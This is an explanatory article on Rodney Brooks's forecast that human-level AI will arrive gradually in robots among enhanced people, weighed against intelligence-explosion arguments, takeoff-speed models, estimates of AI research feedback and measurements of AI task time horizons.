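# Will human-level AI arrive gradually, in robots, alongside enhanced humans?

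## The forecast that general AI will arrive slowly, in robots, among enhanced people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Writers disagree about when it will come, and at least as much about how. One machine might surpass human ability in days, or ability might build up over decades in products that people already own. One of the best-known statements of the second view comes from Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist who ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In 2008 he forecast that AGI would emerge gradually, in robots, within society, while humans enhanced themselves in parallel (hereafter "Brooks's scenario").

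Brooks agreed that machines more intelligent than people would come, but he argued against one idea of the singularity, in which they arrive at a single moment and the future becomes impossible to foresee.

### Brooks's texts of 2000, 2007 and 2008

The forecast began in 2000, when the website Edge asked scientists for the most important unreported story and Brooks (2000) replied with *People are Morphing into Machines*. Reporters kept asking him whether clever robots would one day take over. He had decided they never would, because by then no purely biological people would remain to take over from. Thousands of people already heard through cochlear implants, which feed electrical signals to the nerves, and retina chips were in their first human trials. One of his colleagues, a double amputee, was walking on prototype robot legs. Brooks expected neural internet connections to follow. He predicted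 that examiners would at first ban students from switching them on during the SAT, the American college entrance test, but that soon afterwards a student would hardly stand a chance without one.

The implants, chips and legs all restore an ability that someone has lost. The exam implant is a big step further, because it would enhance a person beyond the normal human range. Brooks's argument needs enhancement, since restoring a patient to normal gives them no lead over a machine, but the only working enhancement he could point to was steroids in sport.

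Brooks was more cautious about robots that year. In *Viewpoint*, an essay that ran partly in Time magazine, Brooks (2000) admitted that the humanoids of the day could not tell a vacuum cleaner from an ironing board and had less dexterity than a one-year-old. He still expected several "species" of robot within a few years. Some would be plain appliances for factories and household chores, and others would be machines that people felt growing empathy for.

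The slogan "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event" was the title of Brooks's keynote at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007. In the partial transcript in goatchurch's *The Panasonic Professor* (2007), Brooks complains that Hollywood imagines the future as today's world with one thing added, such as a superintelligent being. He argued that the world will already have changed by the time general AI appears. Corwin's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007) reports that Brooks compared us to the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons and had no basis for speculating about aircraft noise. Corwin also reports that Brooks thought building an AI by accident was about as likely as accidentally building a 747 in the back yard. In a news story reposted in Rants from the Rookery's *I think I saw this movie* (2007), Brooks predicts that "who is us and who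 is them" will change.

The fullest version of the forecast followed in June 2008, in *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Nanowerk's announcement of the report, *The singularity* (2008), summarized Brooks's essay in it with the line "As our machines become more like us, we will become more like them." The essay, *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (Brooks, 2008), starts from the premise that people are machines made of biomolecules that obey physical rules, so engineers could in principle reproduce human intelligence in silicon and steel. Brooks denied that this would happen through a sudden technological "big bang". He expected mildly intelligent systems to be replaced by better ones, generation after generation, under the usual economic and social pressures. The general AIs that eventually resulted would be robots that had developed alongside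 society, while people would have taken sensors and prostheses into their bodies.

The essay is more hedged than its reputation suggests. Brooks thought the field still needed fundamental breakthroughs, and he allowed that some essential part of intelligence might not be computation. He also wondered whether some kind of AGI already existed, unnoticed, on Google's servers, and had asked Google's Peter Norvig, who had seen no sign of it. The idea is odd because Brooks had just compared creating AI by accident to building a 747 in a back yard, and odder because he expected general AI to have a body.

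### Five claims that can come apart

The scenario reads as one story, but it contains five claims:

1. AI ability grows generation by generation, with no single jump.
2. General AI comes embodied in robots, at home and at work.
3. Ordinary economic and social forces drive the process, and society adapts as it grows.
4. People enhance their own bodies during the same period.
5. People therefore stay a step ahead of the machines.

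Any of the first four claims could be true even if the others are false. For example, software might improve smoothly in data centers while robots stay clumsy, or robots might become common in kitchens without anyone wanting an implant. The fifth claim, however, is a conclusion Brooks draws mainly from the fourth.

Steady gains between generations of systems, roughly in line with the earlier trend, would support claim 1. A single release that gained as much as many earlier ones combined would count against it, especially if it came soon after AI took over the work of improving AI. A pass-or-fail test can make smooth growth look like a leap, because it shows no progress until a system passes, while a test on which systems already score near 100% can hide a leap completely. So the claim needs evidence from several measures on which systems still score well below the maximum.

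Claim 2 is about embodiment, which means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. The weak reading is that general AI will happen to appear in robots. The strong reading is that a machine needs a body to reach general intelligence, or at least reaches it much sooner with one. Brooks has based his career on something close to the strong reading. His 2011 paper *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* discusses a 1948 report in which the mathematician Alan Turing called building a whole artificial person, cameras and motors included, probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine. Turing then rejected that route as too slow and impractical. He recommended starting with a brain more or less without a body and having it work on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

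If software matched people across that list and across office work generally while robots still failed to clear a table, that would be strong evidence against claim 2. Such software could count as AGI only if the term is limited to cognitive tasks, and Brooks's own standard includes skill with the hands. The result could also be mixed. A robot foundation model is a neural network that engineers first train on large, varied data and then use to control robots on many tasks. If robots became capable mostly through what such networks had learned from text and pictures, general AI would have reached robots without first needing a body. Evidence for the claim would be robots that cope with unfamiliar homes and learn things there that software without a body cannot. Teleoperated robots would not count, because a person controls them remotely and supplies the intelligence.

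The third claim is about diffusion, the spread of a working technology through households, firms and institutions, and it has two halves. The first concerns the forces that drive diffusion. Lamis (2007), in *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, reports that Brooks named aging populations as the main source of demand for personal robots and put iRobot's consumer sales at more than 2.5 million. In a 2004 column, Brooks had compared the robots of that year with the computers of 1978 and expected them soon to be as pervasive as the Web. Robot sales that grow as computer sales did would support this. The second half, that society adapts along the way, does not follow from the first, because commercial pressure might push AI out faster than schools, courts and employers can respond. Brooks partly conceded this in 2007. Asked about armed robots, he said in goatchurch's transcript that the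 time to act on independent targeting was now, and that the rules belonged in the Geneva Conventions. His answer implies that adaptation depends on people acting, and that they can act too late. Laws and working habits that change between one generation of AI and the next would support this half of the claim, while a growing number of AI abilities that institutions have not adapted to would count against it.

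Claim 4 would be supported if many healthy people chose devices that take them beyond the normal human range in the years when AI approaches human level. The most commonly discussed device is the brain-computer interface (BCI), which links the brain to a computer by reading or writing brain signals. A BCI that lets a paralyzed patient type restores a lost ability, so thousands of such patients would show only that the engineering is moving in the right direction. In *The Robot Invasion Is Coming—and That’s a Good Thing* (2010), Brooks again conflated restoration with enhancement, predicting that baby boomers would want replacements for worn-out body parts and that an "Augmented Olympics" would follow the Paralympics. Phones and chatbots are harder to classify. They extend what a person can do, but Brooks's 2008 essay is about technology inside heads and bodies, so their success would support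 a looser claim than his.

Claim 5 rests on the idea that people will put into themselves whatever technology goes into the machines. This assumes that an advance moves into a living body about as fast as it moves into a robot, and the essay contains no argument for that. It is also vague about what people will be ahead at. The most direct check is to compare people who use the new technology with the machines working alone. The claim gains support if the person and machine together keep doing better on work that matters, and the person can still catch the machine's mistakes. It loses support if the person adds nothing or makes the result worse. Brooks also says both that no "us" will remain for the robots to conquer and that "we" will stay in front. Both can be true only if "we" refers to the merged people and there are still some unmerged robots.

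### Four tests and a moving date

Brooks did say what general AI would have to be able to do. The 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum lists four capabilities that any true AGI would need, each at the level of a child:

- the object recognition of a 2-year-old
- the language of a 4-year-old
- the manual dexterity of a 6-year-old
- the social understanding of an 8-year-old

The list grew out of his laboratory's working goals. Spinney's 2005 profile, *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, already includes two of the list's four items, the recognition ability of a toddler and the dexterity of a six-year-old.

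A decade after the essay, Brooks explained what he meant in much more detail in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*. The two-year-old can tell that an unfamiliar chair with the wrong number of legs is for sitting on, and can judge whether a rock would do. After seeing one drawing of a giraffe, she can recognize giraffes from then on. The four-year-old takes turns in conversation, understands speech despite strong accents and noise, and follows a thread for many minutes through half-finished sentences. The six-year-old shapes a hand to fit an object before touching it, ties shoelaces, uses chopsticks and can safely pick up a cat. The eight-year-old passes the false-belief task, in which a child watches someone see a toy in box A and leave the room, and the experimenter then moves the toy to box B. Asked where the absent person will look, the child answers box A, which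 requires keeping track of a belief the child knows to be false.

Brooks refused to turn any of this into a formal exam because he expected researchers to game any fixed test. He wanted judgments of competence from people who had spent a long time with both the AI system and children of the right age. His worry is reasonable, but without an agreed test, a skeptic can always say the judges need more time with the system. In 2008 Brooks presented the four as requirements for an AGI, and in 2018 he added that meeting all of them would still be only a small part of the way to human-level intelligence. So failing one of them counts against a claim to have built AGI as he understood it, but meeting all four would not establish that claim.

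In the essay, he strongly suspected that truly artificial intelligences, with cognition and consciousness recognizably like our own, would not come before 2030, which sets an earliest date but doesn't predict when they will arrive. He also guessed there that a machine with the four capabilities might take 10 years or 100. His estimates have moved much later over time. According to Counterbalance's *Embodied Robotics and Emergent Behaviors*, his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines* predicted that by about 2020 people would share the planet with robots that have emotions and desires. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), he put machines as intelligent and as conscious as humans well over 100 years away, and dog-level ones 50 to 100 years away.

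Brooks's 2008 and 2017 statements both include consciousness, so a looser definition does not explain the change between them. Because he includes consciousness, a system could meet the usual definition of AGI, which concerns what a machine can do, and Brooks could still say that the event he described had not happened. He remained optimistic about simpler robots, and in 2017 still expected most baby boomers to have robotic help at home within 20 years. More recently, The New York Times described him, at 70, as skeptical that general-purpose humanoids would reach homes soon.

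### Three rival pictures

The idea Brooks was resisting goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, in a passage quoted by runamock in *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit*. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. The result would be an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing improvement that begins once AI can improve AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the argument, and in late 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a general AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom." Their exchange later became a book. Good's argument doesn't require a robot body or an enhanced human, but it does require each improved machine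 to find the next improvement without the problems getting harder faster than the machines get better at solving them, which the definition alone cannot guarantee.

Despite their public quarrels, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Brooks both expect people to merge with their machines. But Kurzweil expects it soon, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him predicting an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 and people multiplying their intelligence a billionfold through the merger by 2045. In IEEE Spectrum's 2017 survey, he called merging the best strategy for keeping AI safe and thought it unimportant whether the machines sit inside or outside the body. Brooks had presented much the same outcome as something that would simply happen, rather than as a policy to pursue.

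*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer and mathematician who popularized the word "singularity", predicted that the technology to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. In 2008, in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum as Brooks, Vinge wrote that he would still be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030. He listed five possible routes to it: AI in computers, intelligence amplification (interfaces between people and computers that raise human ability), biomedicine, the internet, and networks of embedded chips. Vinge expected some combination of these, but one could advance much faster than another. Brooks's scenario depends on AI and amplification advancing at a similar pace, because if AI reached superhuman intelligence alone, people would encounter it more or less as they are now.

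### Gradual and slow are different things

Brooks's phrase "generation by generation" separates him from Good less than it seems to, because both describe successive generations of machines and differ over how long each generation takes. The introduction to the 2008 report in IEEE Spectrum describes the intelligence explosion as machines producing smarter machines, with weeks or days between generations rather than years or decades.

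Suppose each generation of AI is 20% better than its parent on some scale. After 20 generations, ability has grown by a factor of about 38 (1.2 to the 20th power). The same 20% steps would take 40 years if each generation took two years, but only 20 months if each took one month.

If the first generation of AI takes two years to build, and better AI cuts the time for each later generation to three quarters of the one before, the first ten generations take about seven and a half years and the next ten about five months. Even an endless series of generations would take only eight years, because the times form a geometric series: 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8. Real development would hit some limit before that. But each generation would still improve on the last by only 20%, so the same process would be consistent with both Brooks's view that there will be no jump and Good's forecast of an explosion.

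Progress is gradual if it comes in small steps and slow if it takes a long time. People call takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, slow or fast according to how long it takes, so a takeoff can be both gradual and fast.

Hanson's contribution to the 2008 report illustrates the distinction for the whole economy. As Econlib (2008) quotes him, another transition like the farming and industrial revolutions would speed up growth between 60- and 250-fold, so that a world economy doubling every 15 years or so would soon double in a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and 250 gives about three months and three weeks.) Hanson considered a transition as "gradual", in his power-law sense, as the Industrial Revolution, but "gradual" here describes the shape of the growth curve and doesn't mean that people would have decades to adjust. The roboticist Hans Moravec made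 a similar point about machines in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. He argued that brain complexity grew exponentially while evolution proceeded by trial and error at a roughly steady rate, and that steady engineering could produce the same exponential growth in robots, especially as machines take over more of the design work.

Brooks used exponential curves himself. Lamis reports that in the 2007 keynote, Brooks compared a robot cart that took six hours to cover 20 meters in 1978 with Stanley, the driverless car that completed a desert race course in about the same time in 2005. He concluded that the distance had doubled every two years. He also described iPod storage at a $400 price as doubling every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003. That formula gives about 10,000 gigabytes for 2013, and no iPod ever came close. A smooth curve therefore doesn't guarantee that progress will be slow or that it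 will continue.

People living through such growth may struggle to tell where they are on the curve. Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that a singularity will always seem about to happen, even after the shift has passed. Brooks similarly said that people might not notice it. But the rest of Brooks's scenario depends less on the curve's shape than on its duration. Regulators need years to write rules, surgeons need years to test an implant, and a generation of workers needs even longer to retrain or retire. If AI goes from mildly useful to superhuman in 20 months of small steps, claim 1 holds, but claims 3, 4 and 5 have almost no time to come true.

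## Theoretical arguments about speed and about the need for a body

Whether small steps take decades or months depends largely on how the pace changes once AI does the research that improves AI. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once machines could design better machines there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). But an explosion doesn't follow if the improvements shrink fast enough. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that one designs a successor that is 5% better, and the percentage keeps halving, then no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first, even though each is better than the one that designed it.

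An intelligence explosion needs improvements that stay large and keep coming quickly. But Good assumed a more capable machine than the process needs to begin. A machine can speed up AI research before it beats people at everything, and AI companies already hand much of their programming to AI. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, from people doing nearly all the work to machines doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fade.

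### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about where progress would speed up, and less about whether it would. Yudkowsky argued that people have improved their tools and institutions for thousands of years while their brains stayed much the same, but an AI that rewrites its own design could improve recursively, with each change making it better at improving itself. He thought a single project could therefore leave the rest of the world behind, perhaps within weeks. Hanson also thought the economy might one day double in weeks, but he replied that ability accumulates from many small innovations. These are scattered over many firms that trade with and copy one another, so no single team would own enough of them to outrun everybody else.

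*Foom & Doom 1* describes the typical scenario on Yudkowsky's side: a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months. The small budget now looks outdated. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI companies now deploy more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. Larger budgets don't undermine the argument that AI could recursively improve itself, though, since an expensive AI can improve AI as well as a cheap one can. Hanson's expectation that the first general AIs would be uploaded human brains also looks outdated, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out.

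Another argument for a jump does not depend on recursive self-improvement. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet only people build cities. A modest improvement in AI might likewise cross a threshold and bring an enormous gain. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives two replies. First, evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the things people succeed at. A designer aiming at those things could probably have made something with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was humanlike but somewhat worse. Second, it is unclear how much of human success comes from cleverer individuals and how much from groups that share a language. The first reply seems right for today's industry, which sells the intermediate versions and so has a strong incentive to make them useful.

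### How fast a "slow" takeoff is

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later took up Hanson's side of the argument, though Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He defines a slow takeoff, in a passage quoted by AI Impacts, as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling has to come before a two-year one.

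The world economy could go from ordinary growth to doubling every year in about a decade, and the change would still count as slow under Christiano's definition. At 3% growth a year, the economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

If each generation of Brooks's household robots lasts two years, two generations fit within a four-year doubling. So someone who expects a slow takeoff agrees with Brooks about little except that human-level AI won't arrive in a single leap.

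The definition is also based on economic output rather than on the AI itself. If firms are slow to adopt AI, it could improve gradually for ten years with little effect on output, then raise output suddenly when adoption caught up. That would count as a fast takeoff even though the AI had improved gradually.

### The feedback model

Most recent attempts to make the argument precise borrow an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version that Chan and colleagues use,

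dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of software, measured for instance by how much useful work it does per unit of computing power, and E is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes as research effort grows. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but when it is below 1 the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work. The parameter β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

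While people do the research, E does not depend on A, and if the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as A rises. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same machines, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting that into the equation and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

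where c is a constant. Better software now has two effects. It supplies more researchers, which raises the growth rate, and it leaves them with harder problems, which lowers it. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β or, to put it another way, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. At r = 1 software keeps growing by the same percentage each year, and below 1 the growth rate falls.

r is the number of times output doubles when the total research done so far doubles. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) illustrates an r above 1 with the human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people had more ideas about farming, which made it possible to feed still more people. Such a loop can end even when ideas don't run out. Population growth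 has slowed since the 1960s, as richer families had fewer children, although people still had new ideas about farming.

Suppose the first doubling of software after full automation takes six months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If β = 0.5 and r = 1.2, then λ = 0.6 and the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 1.07, with each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes about 93% as long as the one before. The table shows this case and three others.

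| r | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Doublings in three years | Software level after three years | When the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 107% | 5.2 | about 36 times the start | never |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 100% | 6 | 64 times the start | never |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 93% | 7.4 | about 170 times the start | after about 7.5 years |
| 1.2 | 2 | 76% | no finite answer | no finite answer | after about 2 years |

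If β is 0.5, whether r is above or below 1 matters less over three years than one might expect, although most of the argument about r concerns that question. Software improves 36-fold even at r = 0.8, where the loop steadily weakens. The speed also depends on β, because the exponent λ − β equals β(r − 1). An r of 1.2 therefore gives a much faster explosion when β is 2 than when it is 0.5. The β = 2 case is extreme because it needs λ = 2.4, while Jones's model normally caps λ at 1. Under the cap, the model takes at least about 4.6 years to reach infinity when r is 1.2.

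Nothing in the equation jumps, even in the fastest case, so the model threatens Brooks's scenario only through the dates.

The equation must stop applying before software becomes infinitely good. Ord shows that the choice of equation also matters. If dA/dt is proportional to A log A, for example, growth is faster than exponential, but software never becomes infinitely good. He adds that progress cannot approach a vertical line unless the generation time, the time for one trip around the loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. The curve cannot go vertical as long as each generation needs a new training run, though the gain per generation might be huge.

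### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort in three areas of AI. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The highest, 1.89, is for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The interval for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) extends down to 0.38.

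Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that papers are a poor measure of effort, because language model developers borrow ideas from computer vision research, and companies borrow from universities. They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing budget, and the growth rates they give for those imply an r just under 1.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill list estimates from other kinds of software, ranging from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for problem solvers. For AI research they use 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%.

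Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would become, using the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01). They assume software efficiency starts out doubling every 4.5 months, the recent pace at which better software has cut the computing power needed for training. In their calculation, progress is more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, or about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at the starting pace takes about five weeks. The same calculation makes software infinitely good at about 19 months, so the last part of the acceleration is hard to take literally.

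Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to how these models count researchers. The models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and so separates two things that the models represent with the single letter A. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power yields on tasks that AI already does, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

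Efficiency and capability each have their own r, and an explosion needs both to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks with no extra automated researchers.

Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), and for capability it is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). The capability figure rests partly on an assumption about how research work divides into short and long tasks, under which AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time the length of task it can finish doubles. In 200,000 random draws from the plausible range of each input, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and come from the past. The result depends heavily on the rate of efficiency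 progress, which nobody has measured well. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

All these estimates rely on evidence from years when computing power was growing quickly. Chan and colleagues note that some of the gains researchers credit to better software may have been possible only because of bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, and this would make the estimates too low.

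### Bottlenecks

The most quantified objection is that computing power limits research. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a million automated researchers sharing the same computers would spend most of their time waiting to use them. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power makes up about two-thirds of the input to AI research. If it stays fixed while the number of automated researchers grows, the effective r in their baseline case is a third of the original estimate, and the estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to about 0.6.

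Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labor can replace computing power. In their baseline model, it replaces computing power easily enough that an intelligence explosion could happen with a fixed supply of computers. But if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models, computing power may still be the limit. Parker Whitfill co-wrote both papers, so the same researcher has published figures that support each side. Chan and colleagues reply that developers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, and that more research could improve those predictions, but nobody outside the companies has the data to settle the question.

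Another objection is that AI does only the easy parts of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) represents AI as a robot that helps to pick apples, with the easy parts of research as the low-hanging ones. The robot can pick every apple within its reach and still leave those at the top of the tree, so the pace of research depends heavily on how fast its reach grows.

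Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, similarly find that, across the whole economy, tasks AI cannot yet do need not prevent explosive growth if AI takes them over quickly enough. In their simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Their model also includes a feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research. How quickly AI will take over the last few tasks is still a guess, because no one knows which tasks those will be.

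Time also limits progress. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments have to finish and some discoveries have to come before others. This limit matters because the model may be applied to a very large number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. That would be enough for 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. Economists have tested the equation on growth of a few percent a year, and it may not work at all for a workforce that appears within months.

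Two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considered possible shortages of data, computing power and experiments, and the chance that AI gets better at research without getting better at much else. They didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion in either direction, but this one still counts against Brooks's timetable. Even with an r below 1, a loop that starts from a doubling time of six months can multiply the level of software many times over in three years. For general AI to take decades, full automation would have to be far off, or limited computing power would have to slow research much more than Whitfill and Wu's baseline suggests.

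### Brooks's case for a body

This arithmetic does not involve a body. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and two 1991 papers, *Intelligence without Representation* and *Intelligence without Reason*, Brooks argued that intelligence needs one. He was arguing against the dominant kind of AI at the time, which reasoned with symbols.

Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, later used a program that reasons about cats to illustrate what researchers call the symbol grounding problem: nothing inside the program ties its words to the things they name. Given that every cat is a mammal and that Fluffy is a cat, the program deduces that Fluffy is a mammal. It works exactly the same way if "cat" is replaced with g0537 and "mammal" with g0083. Brooks compares this to learning Korean from a dictionary written entirely in Korean. A person might eventually guess some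 of the words, because the dictionary describes a world that the person already knows, but an alien who had never heard of Earth could not.

Brooks's remedy in 1990 was the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must connect to the world through sensors and motors. A robot connected this way hardly needs an internal description of its surroundings, because it can look at them again. Brooks's laboratory built such robots in layers. The lowest layer steered away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and another sent it towards distant places. Each layer ran more or less directly from sensors to motors and kept working if the layers above it failed. One robot, Herbert, roamed the offices at MIT without a map and collected empty soda cans from desks.

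Brooks also argued from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but great apes appeared about 18 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that moving about and sensing the world are the hard part, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can do those things.

Hans Moravec had made a related observation, now called Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers can match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is very hard. Moravec explained that evolution has had about a billion years to refine seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is recent and works only because the older skills support it.

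The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks. Language took three billion years to evolve, but that could equally mean that language is hard. Evolution also had to produce creatures that survived at every stage, whereas an engineer can start from a later stage.

Moravec's paradox only partly supports Brooks. If reasoning is easier for computers than handling objects, then software that reasons should arrive before robots that can clear a table. Brooks's conclusion that general AI will come first in robots depends on the other half of Moravec's explanation, that reasoning cannot work without the older skills underneath it.

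Turing wanted a machine to have a body for a different reason, so that it could learn, but he was willing to do without one. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, quotes the 1948 report in which Turing wrote that his machine should "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself, and that this would seriously endanger ordinary citizens.

### After language models

Large language models are close to a test of Brooks's argument. Developers trained the early ones on text alone, which puts them in roughly the position of the alien with the Korean dictionary. Brooks says the models were good at language and at general questions without any of the experience of the world that everyone had assumed they would need, and he calls the change "head spinning" for most researchers, himself included. His own approach put millions of simple robots that can avoid furniture into homes,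 but it never produced one that could hold a conversation.

The model's grounding probably comes from the people who wrote its training text. They had bodies and described what they saw and did, so the text contains far more than a dictionary does. Someone could use this to defend the idea that intelligence needs a body, but they would have to give up the claim that the machine needs a body of its own.

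Brooks also complains of the models' "rabid confabulations". People confabulate too, even though they have bodies, so the complaint is not evidence that AI needs a body. It would be if someone showed that training a model in a robot stopped the confabulations.

In his essay on symbols, Brooks gave another defense, that users do the grounding. A search engine doesn't understand a query, so a person chooses the words and judges which results are useful. That described search engines well, but it fits less well when an AI system writes a program, runs it and fixes it when it fails.

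Chan and colleagues note that much recent progress in mathematics and coding came from this kind of practice, in which models try things and learn from whether they succeed. A failed test corrects a model regardless of what people have written on the subject. So perhaps a mind needs contact with something that can prove it wrong. Both a body and a computer that runs code provide that. The difference between the two matters in subjects such as biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment on living things.

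A weaker version of Brooks's claim, that a body makes learning more efficient, is more plausible. A child learns to talk from perhaps a hundred million words at most, while developers train large models on trillions. Some of the difference may come from genes, but a child also sees and handles the things that the words refer to. This could matter soon, because Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support the current pace of progress after 2028. If model-generated data can't fill the gap outside mathematics and code, recordings from robots might become more valuable.

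The argument that AI needs a body holds up best for physical skill. Brooks points out that even the famous successes of machine learning relied on people choosing the right input. Speech recognition, for example, uses ways of processing sound that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs to understand a voice. He sees no equivalent for touch, so he doubts that robots will learn to use their hands by watching videos. A body matters almost by definition for this kind of skill, and Brooks's standard for general AI includes the dexterity of a six-year-old. But his current objection to humanoids, that they cannot learn to use their hands from pictures, is different from his 1990 claim that a machine could not think without a body.

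Bodies also affect the speed of progress through the supply of chips. Software and chip design are desk work, but chip factories have to be physically built, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe a separate loop in which robots build them. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is about 1 even if the robots never improve, and higher if they do. Davidson et al. give this loop about an 80% chance of being able to sustain acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for chip design and 50% for software. These are rough guesses that leave out regulation and other human delays. In this account, the robots join an industry that AI already runs, and general AI would not have to develop inside them.

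## Measurements of how fast AI abilities are improving

The feedback model requires a figure for how fast AI is improving, and claim 1 depends on whether gains between generations have stayed close to the earlier trend. AI ability has no natural unit, so researchers use indirect measures. The main ones all show rapid improvement but differ on when it sped up.

### Task time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the length of task that an AI system can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates the length of most tasks by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them, then averaging the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that works through a task step by step, tries each task six times. METR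 then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon may also be much more or less than 50% likely to succeed on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

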